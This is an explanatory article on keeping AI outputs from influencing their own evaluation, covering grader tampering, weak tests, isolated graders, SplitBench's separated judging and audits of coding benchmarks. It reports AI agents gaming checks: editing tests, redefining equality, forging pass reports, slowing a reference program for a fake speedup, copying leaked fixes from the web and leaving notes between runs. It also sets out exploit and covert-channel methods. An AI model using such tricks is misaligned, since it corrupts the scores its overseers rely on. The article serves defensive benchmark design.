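# Keeping AI outputs from influencing their own evaluation: isolated graders, restricted answers and separated execution

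## How a candidate can reach the thing that scores it

Developers of AI systems often get better results by producing many outputs and keeping the best one. A coding tool can write twenty versions of a function and return the version that passes the most tests. An evolutionary algorithm breeds thousands of designs and keeps those that perform best on some measurement. A candidate is any output to be scored, such as an answer, a proof, a program, a plan or a changed set of files. A grader is the program, language model or person that scores a candidate. Selection is the whole procedure of generating or listing candidates, scoring each one and keeping the one with the best score.

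The highest score is useful only if it reflects the candidate's quality, and some candidates can affect their own scores. Scoring can change when a program runs, a person reads a report or a company carries out a plan. Engineers and theorists have proposed three main kinds of protection: graders that candidates cannot write to, answers limited to a few bits or a fixed list, and a separation between producing an output and running it, judging it or acting on it. Which of them helps depends on how the candidate can influence its score.

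### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguished two types of optimisation. A selection process can produce any option in its search space, get feedback on it, discard it and try another, and only the final output matters. A control process follows a single path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors and actuators but only one flight, so every correction changes which corrections remain possible. One type of process often contains the other. A chess program is a controller within the game, since every move counts, but it chooses each move by searching through many and scoring them.

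One feature of selection, according to Demski, is that an option's quality does not depend on earlier choices. He notes an exception, "an objective function which depends on its choices during search", but treats it as a weird case in decision theory that is not very interesting for his purposes. The exception is no longer unusual when candidates are programs that run or texts that persuade. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection to using natural selection as an example of selection, because organisms make up much of one another's environment, so the fitness of each depends on which others came before.

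Benchmarks for coding agents (AI systems that write and run code on their own) also combine selection and control. The benchmark selects by comparing finished pieces of work, but each agent produces its work through control, issuing commands on a computer where each command changes the state in which the next one runs. If the work is then graded on that same computer, whatever the agent left there is still in place.

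### The condition on scores

Choosing the candidate with the highest score can be trusted only if the candidate's existence doesn't change the scoring rule. Let s₀ be the rule without the candidate, and s the rule once the candidate exists and may have run. Then s(x) must equal s₀(x) for every candidate x in the pool. A candidate can still affect its own score through its quality, because s₀ gives good programs higher scores than bad ones.

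Suppose three programs score 60, 70 and 80 on a set of tests. A fourth would score 40, but it contains a line that opens the results file and writes 100 beside its own name. Selecting the highest score selects the fourth program, so the user gets a 40 when an 80 was available. The average of the four scores rises only from 62.5 to 77.5, so a person watching averages would see some inflation and might dismiss it. But the highest score no longer carries any information about quality. Adding better honest candidates doesn't fix this, because even a hundred programs that each score 95 would lose to the false 100.

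The condition covers every candidate in the pool because one candidate can corrupt the scores of the others. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolution inside computers. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by breeding variants and scoring them on tests. In one set of experiments, the score measured how far a program's output was from a target output stored in text files. After several generations, many variants suddenly received perfect scores although they were still visibly broken. One variant had deleted the target files when it ran, which made the test function give full marks to it and all the others. Since that variant scored no higher than the rest, comparing candidates could not have singled it out.

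*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) formalises a related condition for agents that learn to act from numerical rewards. In one example, an agent in a small grid world pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Special floor tiles hold the parameters that make a rock or a diamond worth plus or minus one point. The designers want diamonds, but an ordinary reward-maximising agent walks over the tiles, sets both values to plus one and collects everything. One remedy in the paper is to reward the agent using the reward function that would exist if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, in this case walking to the user and staying there. Under that policy, the user would have set the parameters to favour diamonds. An agent that has learned how the user updates the parameters can predict this, so it gathers diamonds whatever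 the tiles currently hold.

Everitt and colleagues also note that such an agent may ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the harmless policy. Selection has the same problem. The GenProg researchers changed their scoring after they found the deleted files, so a candidate caused that change too. It is sensible to read the condition as applying within a round. No candidate changes the rule during scoring, and when people repair the grader, they start a new round and score everything again.

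### Why search finds rare tampering

Tampering means that a candidate raises its score by changing the grader, the grader's inputs or the grader's reports, instead of by being better. It doesn't require intent. GenProg generated its variants through random changes, and the deletion was kept because the test function rewarded it.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 tampers, that tampering earns the top score, and that no honest candidate reaches it. If candidates are independent, a pool of N contains no tampering candidate with probability (1 − p)^N, so it contains at least one with probability

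1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate independently has a probability p = 0.001 of tampering with its score, the chance that a pool contains at least one tampering candidate is about 9.5% for 100 candidates, 63% for 1,000 and over 99.99% for 10,000. Selection returns a tampering candidate with the same probability, because any such candidate outranks all the honest ones. A careful reviewer who inspected 100 candidates before the search began would have found nothing about nine times in ten.

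In practice, candidates don't all have the same probability p of tampering. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the chance that at least one of n queries produces a given behaviour as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − pₙ). For a fixed average, unequal probabilities raise this chance. In the extreme case, one prompt in 1,000 always yields tampering and the rest never do. The average is still 0.001, but a pool with one candidate from each prompt is certain to contain tampering. Jones and colleagues measured behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, not tampering, but the problem of scale is the same. Prompts that a model almost always refused had small, non-zero chances of success, and the largest of these chances grew predictably with the number of prompts. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor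 of ten of the true worst case in 86% of the misuse tests. Dependence between candidates can have the opposite effect. For example, if a whole batch tampers together or not at all, making the batch bigger adds no risk.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) gives a rough indication of p in practice. It reports a search of logs from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests without a general fix, and o3 passed 2 of 498 after it looked up a newer version of the software. These figures give at most the order of magnitude of p, because they come from single attempts at many tasks rather than repeated attempts at one, and neither trick is tampering in the strict sense. Even if p is only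 one in 100, a pool of 100 attempts has a 63% chance of containing at least one that tampers.

Later models attempt such things more often, at least in some settings. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear trend as capability rose. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. At that rate, 20 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one attempt. AISI's use of "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply deceptive intent. Whether a model meant to deceive is irrelevant to measurement anyway, because what matters, according to CAISI's parent agency NIST, is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent.

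The p in the formula is how often candidates try to tamper multiplied by how often those attempts succeed. In the CAISI logs, several models edited the test files on SWE-bench Verified, but none gained anything because the scoring system restores those files before it grades. Training a model to tamper half as often helps little, because doubling the pool cancels the gain. If tampering never works, no attempt succeeds however large the pool, and this is the main argument for building protection into the grading instead of relying on well-behaved candidates.

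The formula also treats p as fixed, but p rises in a search that learns from its scores. GenProg gave more offspring to variants that passed more tests, so a trick that was rare in one generation could be common a few generations later.

### Four routes from candidate to score

The most direct route is to write to the grader's tests, scoring code, stored answers or results file. The fourth program in the toy example does this, and so did the GenProg variant that deleted the targets. Everitt and colleagues distinguish changing the reward function from changing the information it receives, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived. In both cases the candidate alters something the grader relies on. An isolated grader, which runs where neither the candidate nor its producer can write, is meant to block this route. Grading a program usually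 means running it, which complicates isolation, so a stricter design runs the candidate in one place and judges its outputs in another.

A grader that nobody can alter may still leak the expected answers. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent must extend a small scripting language so that taking every second letter of "abcdef" yields "ace". An agent that finds "ace" in the tests can return that string and skip the work. CAISI found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file within the agents' reach. Such leaks leave the scoring rule unchanged, but they let a candidate produce the right output without a real solution. The condition on scores therefore needs a second condition alongside it, that neither the candidate nor its producer may have access to hidden data, meaning the expected answers and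 unreleased test inputs. Write protection doesn't stop anyone from reading the answers, so they have to stay out of every environment in which the candidate or its producer runs, and out of reach over the network.

A candidate can also reach its grader through the content that the grader must process to grade it. In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by opening with a move at very distant coordinates. The opposing programs enlarged their boards in memory to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The network had no access to its opponents' files and could send only moves. Where the grader is a language model or a person, the same channel can carry flattery, a misleading argument or an instruction. Isolation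 leaves this channel open by design, so the measures against it restrict what may pass: a strict format, a size limit, a formal proof that a small program checks or, most restrictively, a choice from a short, fixed list. The remaining danger depends on the candidate's expressiveness, meaning how much its format allows it to say or do.

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks on coding benchmarks into six classes, which mostly amount to writing, reading and crafted content. Outside benchmarks, a candidate can also leave the grader alone and change what it will later measure. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state so that they give more likes. If that is right, the likes are counted accurately, but the algorithm has changed the users it was supposed to serve. Or suppose that publishing a forecast of a bank run causes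 the run. The forecast gets full marks but would have scored badly if it had not been published, which violates the condition on scores. Isolating the grader does not help in these cases, because it is already measuring the right thing. The countermeasure is to separate producing an answer from acting on it, for example by scoring the answer before anyone outside sees it. Designs for oracles, AI systems that can affect the world only by answering questions, are meant to maintain this separation.

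### Tampering and weak tests

A candidate can get an undeserved score without interfering with the grader. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. Another project limited how much processor time a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever. In both cases the grader worked as built, but its test was too weak to reject candidates that did not do the task. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning, between reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward.

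A practical way to tell tampering from a weak test is to score the suspect candidate again with a fresh copy of the grader in a clean environment. The variant that deleted the target files loses its perfect score if the files are restored and kept out of its reach, while the empty list still passes. The check is less decisive for crafted content, since a message that crashes one copy of a grader will also crash the next. Such content counts as tampering if it stops the grader from working as built, whether by crashing it or taking it over. If the grader runs normally but gives a high mark through bad judgment, the test is weak, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* accordingly counts inputs crafted to fool a reward model as gaming.

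Isolating the grader prevents tampering, but it doesn't fix tests that accept wrong answers. Houlamy and colleagues built a grading framework, SplitBench, that keeps the expected answers and the verdict away from the candidate, then had an AI attacker try to pass 180 tasks without solving them. The attacker got 64 undeserved passes. None came through a flaw in the framework, and 47 of them, on 34 different tasks, exploited tests that were too loose in the original benchmarks. One task was to count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset. Its test checked only whether the correct number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so the attacker passed by submitting a file containing every number below ten million.

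Selection favors candidates that exploit weak tests just as it favors those that tamper with unprotected results files. The pool-size formula applies to any candidate with an undeserved top score, so if one in 1,000 passes a weak test by returning the empty list, a pool of 10,000 will almost certainly contain one, however well the grader is shielded. The remedy is a better test, but nobody knows how well that works for tasks that are hard to specify. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that improving the reward model solves gaming in principle. Whether it can do so in practice is, according to the paper, "arguably one of the biggest open questions" for its approach.

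## Graders that candidates cannot write to

Benchmark designers have built several approximations to an isolated grader, and most of the evidence about them comes from coding agents. Isolating the grader is especially hard there, because the agent has a whole computer to work on and the candidate is usually a program the grader has to run.

### Three arrangements, from weakest to strongest

The weakest arrangement is a shared environment with read-only files. The agent works in a container, a walled-off set of files and processes on a larger machine, and the grader later runs in the same container. The agent's user account can't change the files that hold the tests and the scoring code. But the agent can still change the programs that the tests call, the packages they load and the settings those packages read, and it can leave processes running. The Task Standard of METR, an organisation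 that evaluates AI models, works roughly like this. It runs the scoring code in the agent's container and separates the two by user account, according to Houlamy and colleagues.

Starting the grader late is somewhat safer. The operator stops the agent, ends its remaining processes, and only then starts the grader and brings in the hidden tests. The agent therefore can't read the tests, and none of its background processes can overwrite the score. But the grader still has to use the disk that the agent left behind. In Inspect AI, an evaluation framework, the scoring code runs outside the agent's sandbox. A scorer that needs to run the agent's program, though, typically does so inside that sandbox, where any altered tools are still in place.

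The strongest of the three is a separate grader on a clean image, the saved disk state from which a container starts. The operator starts a new container that the agent has never touched and copies in only named outputs, such as one answer file. Altered tools and leftover processes stay behind in the agent's container. Harbor (2026), a framework for packaging agent tasks, added this option in May 2026. The drawback, according to its announcement, is that the grader can access only the copied files, not the full state of the agent's container. If a task is to get a server running, the grader can't just check whether the server is running.

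A grader that runs in a clean image is still exposed to whatever the operator copies into it. If that is a program, the grader has to run it, usually alongside the tests. If the operator copies in the agent's whole working folder, the clean image may protect very little.

### Why protected test files don't protect the result

In SWE-bench, an agent receives a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The grading program applies the patch in a fresh container, restores the project's official test files, runs them and reads the result from the test log. Restoring the files has the same effect as making them read-only, so the models in the CAISI logs gained nothing by editing them.

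The result depends on more than the test files, however. It can be written as

v = R(T, C, E),

where T is the test files, C is the candidate's code, and E is everything else in the environment: the program that runs the tests, its settings, the packages it loads and the log it writes. Restoring the test files fixes T. A candidate that can change E can still change v without being any better at the task.

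*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that this gap was enough to defeat the benchmark. A patch may add new files, which the restoration step doesn't remove, and the testing software loads certain files automatically. A very short addition of this kind made nearly every task in SWE-bench count as solved, even though the tests were correct and unaltered. The fresh container didn't prevent this, because the patch brought the added file into it. Wang and colleagues call the flaw a trust-boundary violation, because the grading program accepts a report from inside a container that the submitted code can control.

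### Six classes of attack

Houlamy and colleagues' six classes of known attack help show which gaps each arrangement closes. In one class, disclosure, the agent obtains the expected answers or hidden tests. METR reported that one model searched the scoring program while it was running and retrieved an answer the program had already calculated. A grader that starts after the agent finishes or runs outside the agent's container prevents this, provided the answers were never in the container in some other form.

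A candidate can forge the observations a grader relies on if the grader accepts a report of success without checking it, as in SWE-bench. Starting from a clean image doesn't prevent this if the candidate's code runs alongside the tests and can influence what they report.

In the most familiar class, the agent alters the tests, the scoring code or the tools they depend on. The benchmark ImpossibleBench was built to reveal this. Its tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Some agents edited the tests, and others redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Grading in a clean image discards edits made on the agent's machine, but it doesn't remove a redefinition inside the submitted code.

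Test cases interfere with each other when one leaves something behind that affects the next. In one task from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the grader runs the Python half of a program and then its compiled C half in the same environment, so the first half can replace the second. Preventing this requires a fresh environment for every case, which none of the three arrangements includes by itself.

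Malicious evidence is output crafted to exploit whatever reads it. In their own work, Houlamy and colleagues found a grader that reserved memory based on a number the candidate reported, so a huge number could have exhausted the machine's memory. Graders for programming competitions have long had similar problems with submissions that fill the disk. Limits on size and format help wherever the grader runs.

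The last class is misuse of permitted access, in which an agent uses an allowed service for something the task doesn't need. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online and one in which o3 did. In tests at OpenAI, agents used the shared login of a permitted software server to leave notes for one another between runs. A list of allowed destinations would not have caught the notes, because the server was on the list. Houlamy and colleagues rate no framework, including their own, as fully preventing this class.

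Their comparison of frameworks also shows the limits of using a separate grader. Harbor's shared container doesn't prevent forged observations, changed checks or interference between cases. Its separate grader helps against changed checks but doesn't prevent the other two.

### What the audits found

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to audit benchmarks. The agent maps where a benchmark's grader handles data that a candidate controls, checks those points against eight types of flaw, and builds a working exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only what a model could see and do in a normal run. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten popular benchmarks, which cover software, web browsing, desktop use and other work. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

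Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The flaws that affected every task caused the harm, especially sharing an environment with the grader and trusting reports from untrusted code.

A coding agent then patched each benchmark and BenchJack attacked again. Nearly all the original exploits stopped working, but new ones often replaced them, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues conclude that such flaws are "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". On four benchmarks with better initial designs, three rounds of patching brought the exploitable share below 10%, and to zero on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack could find no more exploits in those two, but some may still exist.

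In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work. The models couldn't see the grader's code. A language model then separated exploits from honest solutions among the passing runs, and the team checked by hand the first 49 tasks it flagged and found no errors. At least one exploit worked on 323 tasks, or 16%.

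That count is uncertain. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 3,632 successful attacks but attributes them to 409 of 1,860 tasks, or 22%. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reports 47 exploitable tasks out of 89, up from 13 in the earlier paper. Both papers report 238 exploitable tasks in the SETA benchmark, so they disagree only about the Terminal-Bench family, whose member benchmarks overlap. Either total is best read as a minimum, since the attackers worked without the grader's code and made a limited number of attempts.

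Zhong and colleagues also tried to repair graders automatically with a "hacker-fixer loop". One model looks for an exploit, another patches the grader against it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that the patched grader still accepts real solutions. The cycle repeats until the attacker fails or the budget runs out. The success rate of publicly known exploits fell from 62% to 0% on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics processors, but only from 50% to 39% on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks. A repair found on one KernelBench task protects the rest because they all share a grader, whereas each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests.

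Letting the attacking model read the grader's code made the loop more effective. On one KernelBench task, the attacker saw that the score was the reference program's running time divided by the candidate's, so it slowed down the reference program. The grader reported a 93,862-fold speedup. In 49 attempts without access to the code, the attacker never came up with this approach.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, asked how many exploits isolation would have prevented. Annotators examined 456 agent runs, selected from more than 31,000 public ones, and found 419 separate exploit episodes. Four of the paper's seven dimensions of score integrity concern the boundary around the grader: whether the agent can see protected data, control the grader's files, pass in undeclared material or supply the score itself. On each of these, a separate grader would have closed the exploit routes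 for 82–95% of the affected tasks. Read-only files would have closed them for about a third of the tasks in which agents controlled the grader's files, and would only have narrowed the routes for undeclared material and self-supplied scores.

No isolation mechanism improved two of the other dimensions: whether graders treat a crash or a missing result as a pass, and whether the evidence they accept means what the benchmark's designers intended. The second is the problem of weak tests again.

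BenchShield also describes two exploits that earned full marks without breaching the grader's isolated container. In a theorem-proving task, the agent submitted source code that switched off part of the proof checker. In a data-matching task, it downloaded the correct labels from the task's public repository and converted them into the required format.

Zheng and colleagues got the 82–95% figure by working out which exploits in finished runs each mechanism would have blocked. The agents in those runs had no reason to look for ways around mechanisms that weren't in place, which limits how well the figure applies to search.

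### Attacking a separate grader

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues did let the attackers look. They moved the graders of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks to clean containers, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with GPT-5.6-Luna, a comparatively weak model. Three stronger models then attacked the tasks at each stage. Claude Opus 5 was the most successful, and the table gives the share of its attempts that earned full marks without doing the task.

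| What the attacker knew | Shared environment | Separate grader | Separate grader after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Publicly documented exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The grader's source code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation was very effective against reused tricks but did almost nothing against an attacker that could read the grader's code. BenchShield's much more favourable estimate is consistent with this, because it counted the old attack routes that were closed and couldn't count new ones that were found. The repairs brought a real further gain and did little harm to honest work, as Opus 5's rate of legitimate success fell only from 93.1% to 91.2%.

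The 63.1% comes from a strong model that was told to cheat and given the grader's code, so it doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use. It also includes passes through weak tests, since the judge counted any full mark without a genuine solution. The figure is still relevant to selection because many benchmarks publish their grading code, and a large enough search may find by chance an exploit that a reader of the code would find quickly.

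The successes were also spread very unevenly across tasks. An attacker who knew only the task made three attempts at each one. If every attempt had had the same independent 12.1% chance of success, about 32% of tasks would have been exploited at least once. The actual share was 17.6% (18 of 102 tasks), and about two thirds of the attempts on those 18 succeeded. The average rate is therefore a misleading guide to the risk in a bigger pool of attempts. On a vulnerable task, even five such attempts would almost certainly include an exploit. On the other 84 tasks the risk per attempt is lower, though three failures can't show that it is zero.

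Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without separation, the attacker that read the code still succeeded in 92.8% of attempts after 15 rounds of repair, and publicly documented exploits still worked 82.0% of the time. When they kept separation but didn't let the repairs change the list of files copied to the grader, the attacker that read the code succeeded in 86.6% of attempts. So the choice of which files to copy matters a good deal, as the SWE-bench patch also suggests.

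In one task, to fix a fault in the astronomy package Astropy, the attacks changed as the grader was repaired. The separate grader at first received the whole project folder, so tests submitted by the agent could replace the real ones. A repair limited the transfer to a single file. The attacker then used code in that file to disable the function that compared results, and after another repair it overwrote the replacement function. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. All three of Opus 5's attacks failed against the final version, but all three succeeded against a version repaired only once, using a batch of earlier exploits.

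Several of these attacks depended on the candidate's code running in the same place as the check on its results. Houlamy and colleagues criticize the whole approach for this, and their framework, SplitBench, moves the final judgment elsewhere.

### Keeping the answers out of reach

Benchmarks made from old software bugs are especially at risk of agents looking up the answers, because the projects have since published the fixes. Jain measured this effect for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*.

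Jain first had a model audit 731 runs of Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the runs, the agent had found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In 9%, it had found the fix in the project's version history, which included changes made after the bug report. Among successful runs, 63% had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

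Cursor then ran the benchmark under stricter conditions. It removed the project history before the agent started, restored it only for scoring, and blocked network access except to a list of software package sources. Scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

Opus's score dropped much less than the audit alone would suggest. If 63% of its successes came from retrieval, those runs made up about 55 points of its score, yet it lost only 14. Opus could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieval, but used it when it was available. A judge reading the transcripts would therefore overstate how much the leak inflated the score, and a score from the open setup can't show which tasks the model could solve on its own.

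The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, so its score from the open setup was close to accurate. GPT models generally had smaller gaps than the newer Claude models, and their gaps didn't grow in the same way between versions. The size of the gap also depended on the instructions, since agents tried to retrieve fixes more often when told to keep working without stopping. A network block may also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, so leaked answers may not explain the whole drop. SWE-bench has since removed later history from its own images.

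In the BenchJack study, repeated patching worked well on four benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. A benchmark can resist one kind of attack fairly well and still have answers that can be found by searching the web.

### Isolation in 2026 benchmarks and training

Developers have begun to apply these lessons in training, where an undeserved reward also reinforces whatever behavior earned it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run with more than 100 million attempts over four weeks. Reflection graded software patches in a separate environment and removed later history from the agent's copy of the project. For command-line tasks, it started with a shared environment, found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and switched to separate ones. It also discarded every command-line task that an attacking agent managed to exploit. For software tasks, another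 model inspected passing solutions and gave zero reward to any it judged to be exploits.

In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) assume that submitted code may be hostile. Their benchmark grades a copy of the agent's workspace in a separate container and rebuilds the program from source, so a doctored executable in the workspace has no effect. The code runs under an account that cannot write the score or read the expected outputs. Some of these rules respond to exploits against early versions. On one task, a background process rewrote the score file. On another, a submitted program read the expected outputs and passed 62 of 133 cases. An attack on a speed test stored earlier results and returned them when the same inputs recurred, for an apparent speedup of 194 times, compared with 38 for the reference solution. Account restrictions would not have stopped this, so the grader now varies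 the inputs on every timed run.

*Signed RL Environments* (2026) further limits what the candidate's code can report. The grader has no network access, and each hidden test case runs in its own process, which can return only its own answer, so printing a message that looks like a passing result has no effect. The score is a fixed calculation from signed records of the run, so a laboratory can recompute it later and compare.

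Some benchmarks still grade inside the agent's container. In *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), the grader is a language model that reads the agent's whole transcript, inspects its code and may open the finished application in a browser. The benchmark copies in the marking criteria only after the agent has finished, stops leftover processes, and takes the grade from the grader's own output instead of from a file that the agent could modify. These measures are sensible for a grader that starts after the agent finishes, but if the agent has altered the system's packages, the benchmark records a warning. Grading in a clean image would leave the altered packages behind.

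## Separating the running of a candidate from the judging of its results

A grader can check an answer file by reading it, but it has to run most programs to check them. A typical test calls a function, compares the result with an expected value and records a pass or a fail. If the candidate's code runs in the same process (a running program and its memory) as the test, that code can look up the expected value, replace the comparison or record the pass itself. A clean image removes whatever the agent left on its own machine, but the test still needs the candidate's code to run.

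The solution is to run the candidate's code in one place, and to store the expected values and do the comparison in another that the code can't reach.

### What programming contests learned

Programming contests had this problem long before coding agents existed. Contestants submit programs, and a contest system compiles them, runs them on secret inputs and awards points. In 2006, Forišek's *Security of Programming Contest Systems* proposed designing such a system as a secure IT system, using known methods from computer security.

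Starting in 2010, the International Olympiad in Informatics for a while had contestants write functions instead of whole programs, and the contest system combined those functions with its own grading code in a single process (Mareš, 2021, *Security of Grading Systems*). In Mareš's example, the grader picks a secret number between 0 and one million, and the contestant's code has to find it with at most 20 questions of the form "is it less than x?" Twenty questions are just enough if each one halves the range, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The grader counts the questions, but the contestant's code can use the operating system to copy the whole process, including the grader. It asks its question in the copy, passes the answer back to the original process and ends the copy. The count in the original process stays at zero, so the code can ask any number of questions.

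The organisers tried to hide the grader's workings. They gave its internal functions obscure names and had it start its output file with a secret string that a forged file would lack. A contestant could get around this by supplying their own version of the standard function for writing to files. The grader then called that version and passed it the output, including the secret string. Some real cheating attempts succeeded. Mareš considers further patching futile, because nobody can maintain a proper security boundary between two machine-code programs inside one process.

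The paper recommends dividing the system into trusted parts and parts that run submitted code, with a narrow and well-defined interface between them. The system should check answers outside the sandbox after the program has stopped. If a task requires interaction, as the guessing game does, the grader can run as a separate process and exchange messages with the contestant's program. This may be too slow for tasks with very frequent exchanges, and Mareš leaves that case partly open.

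Even a narrow interface can leak secret information. Contest systems often tell contestants how much time and memory each test used. A program can encode 8 bits about the secret input by using anywhere from 1 to 256 megabytes, and another 5 by running for one of 49 distinguishable lengths of time. This covert channel (a route for information that nobody designed to carry it) leaks 13 bits per test. Any search that shows the producer its scores and lets it try again has some version of this leak.

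Many graders still aren't built this way. In *Real-World Study of the Security of Educational Test Systems*, Gast, Felix and colleagues examined 11 systems that universities used to test students' programs in 2023 and 2024, and found at least one vulnerability in every one. On one system, a student could leak a 26-character login token over 26 test runs by making each run pause for a number of seconds that encoded one character. This would take about 16 minutes on average. Another system ran its checks in a separate container, but students could change the sequence of steps that launched the tests, and the socket that controls the container software was exposed. The commercial platform Gradescope has had vulnerable graders since 2016, according to the blog post *gradescope autograder security*, and the company has indicated that it can't distribute a general fix.

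### The design of SplitBench

In SplitBench, Houlamy and colleagues apply the contest organisers' principle to coding agents. A contest entry is one program, but an agent leaves behind a whole modified computer, so SplitBench reduces that computer to a limited set of files. The agent works in one environment, its candidate runs in a second, fresh one, and a program outside both, called the trusted judge, decides the verdict. Only the trusted judge works with the expected answers.

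The design assumes that the candidate's code controls everything in the test environment, including the software that reports results. In the earlier formula, v = R(T, C, E), a candidate could change the result through its surroundings, E. In SplitBench the result is

v = J(h, o),

where J is the judge's rule, h is the hidden data and o is the observation that comes back from the test environment. The candidate may have complete control over o, but it has none over J or h. A forged message that all tests passed achieves nothing, because J looks for the right values in o. The judge's code can even be public. Only the hidden data has to stay secret, along with a random seed from which the judge draws test inputs when the original tests used random ones.

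The judge can check a candidate passively, by reading its files without running them, or actively, by running it on test inputs and examining the output. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to find the winning moves in a picture of a chessboard and write them to a file. A passive check reads that file up to a size limit and compares the moves with the expected ones.

Developers can write an active check by accident, because opening some file formats runs code stored inside them. Zheng and colleagues' annotators repeatedly found graders that opened agents' files in such formats, including Python's pickle, and so let the agents' code run during grading.

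### One task from start to finish

The slicing task mentioned earlier comes from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects. The agent must change the interpreter for ABS, the program that runs code in this small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which takes every second letter, gives "ace". The original benchmark runs the agent's code together with a single test file containing the expression, the expected "ace" and the comparison, but SplitBench separates the contents of that file.

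1. The agent changes the interpreter in its own environment. It can try out any expressions it likes, but these trials don't count.
2. When the agent has stopped, SplitBench compares the interpreter's folder with the original and captures the files that changed. It skips test files and compiled leftovers, and it limits the number and size of the files. Anything the agent altered elsewhere on the machine stays behind.
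3. SplitBench copies the captured files onto a fresh copy of the original environment, builds the interpreter once and saves a snapshot.
4. A new test environment starts from the snapshot. The judge sends it a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, without the expected values.
5. A small program, the adapter, runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the type and value of the result, such as the text "ace". It compares nothing.
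6. SplitBench checks that the returned data has the declared fields and keeps within the size limits. It also records for itself which case the data came from, so a candidate can't pass off one case's results as another's.
7. The judge compares every value with the hidden one.

The complete task has 109 inputs in four groups. Each group gets its own test environment, which SplitBench destroys afterwards, so nothing carries over from one group to the next. A single wrong value, crash, timeout or malformed reply fails the candidate.

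The candidate receives the expressions only after the agent has stopped, in an environment with no network, so it can't look anything up online or send the expressions back to the agent. To return "ace", it has to compute the value itself or already have the answer stored. Stored answers are a real possibility because DeepSWE's tests are public.

Other projects have built partial versions of the same idea. In October 2026, Harbor's developers proposed a tool that runs submitted code under a restricted account inside the grader's container. The expected answers stay in that container, so keeping them secret depends on file permissions. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a purpose-built grader that keeps expected answers and private seeds outside the agent's workspace. Before using it in an experiment, the researchers attacked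 it with forged success messages, constant answers and attempts to read the answer files, and required every attack to fail.

### Converting two benchmarks

Splitting a test this way requires an adapter and a judge for every task, which came to 560 lines of code for the ABS task. Houlamy and colleagues gave this work to AI agents. One agent converted a task, a second agent reviewed the conversion by looking for ways to break it, and the two repeated this until the reviewer approved. The median cost was about $10 per task. The reviewer sent back findings on 173 of the 180 conversions it eventually approved, including at least one security problem in 67 of them, so a single pass by one agent would have produced a much weaker benchmark.

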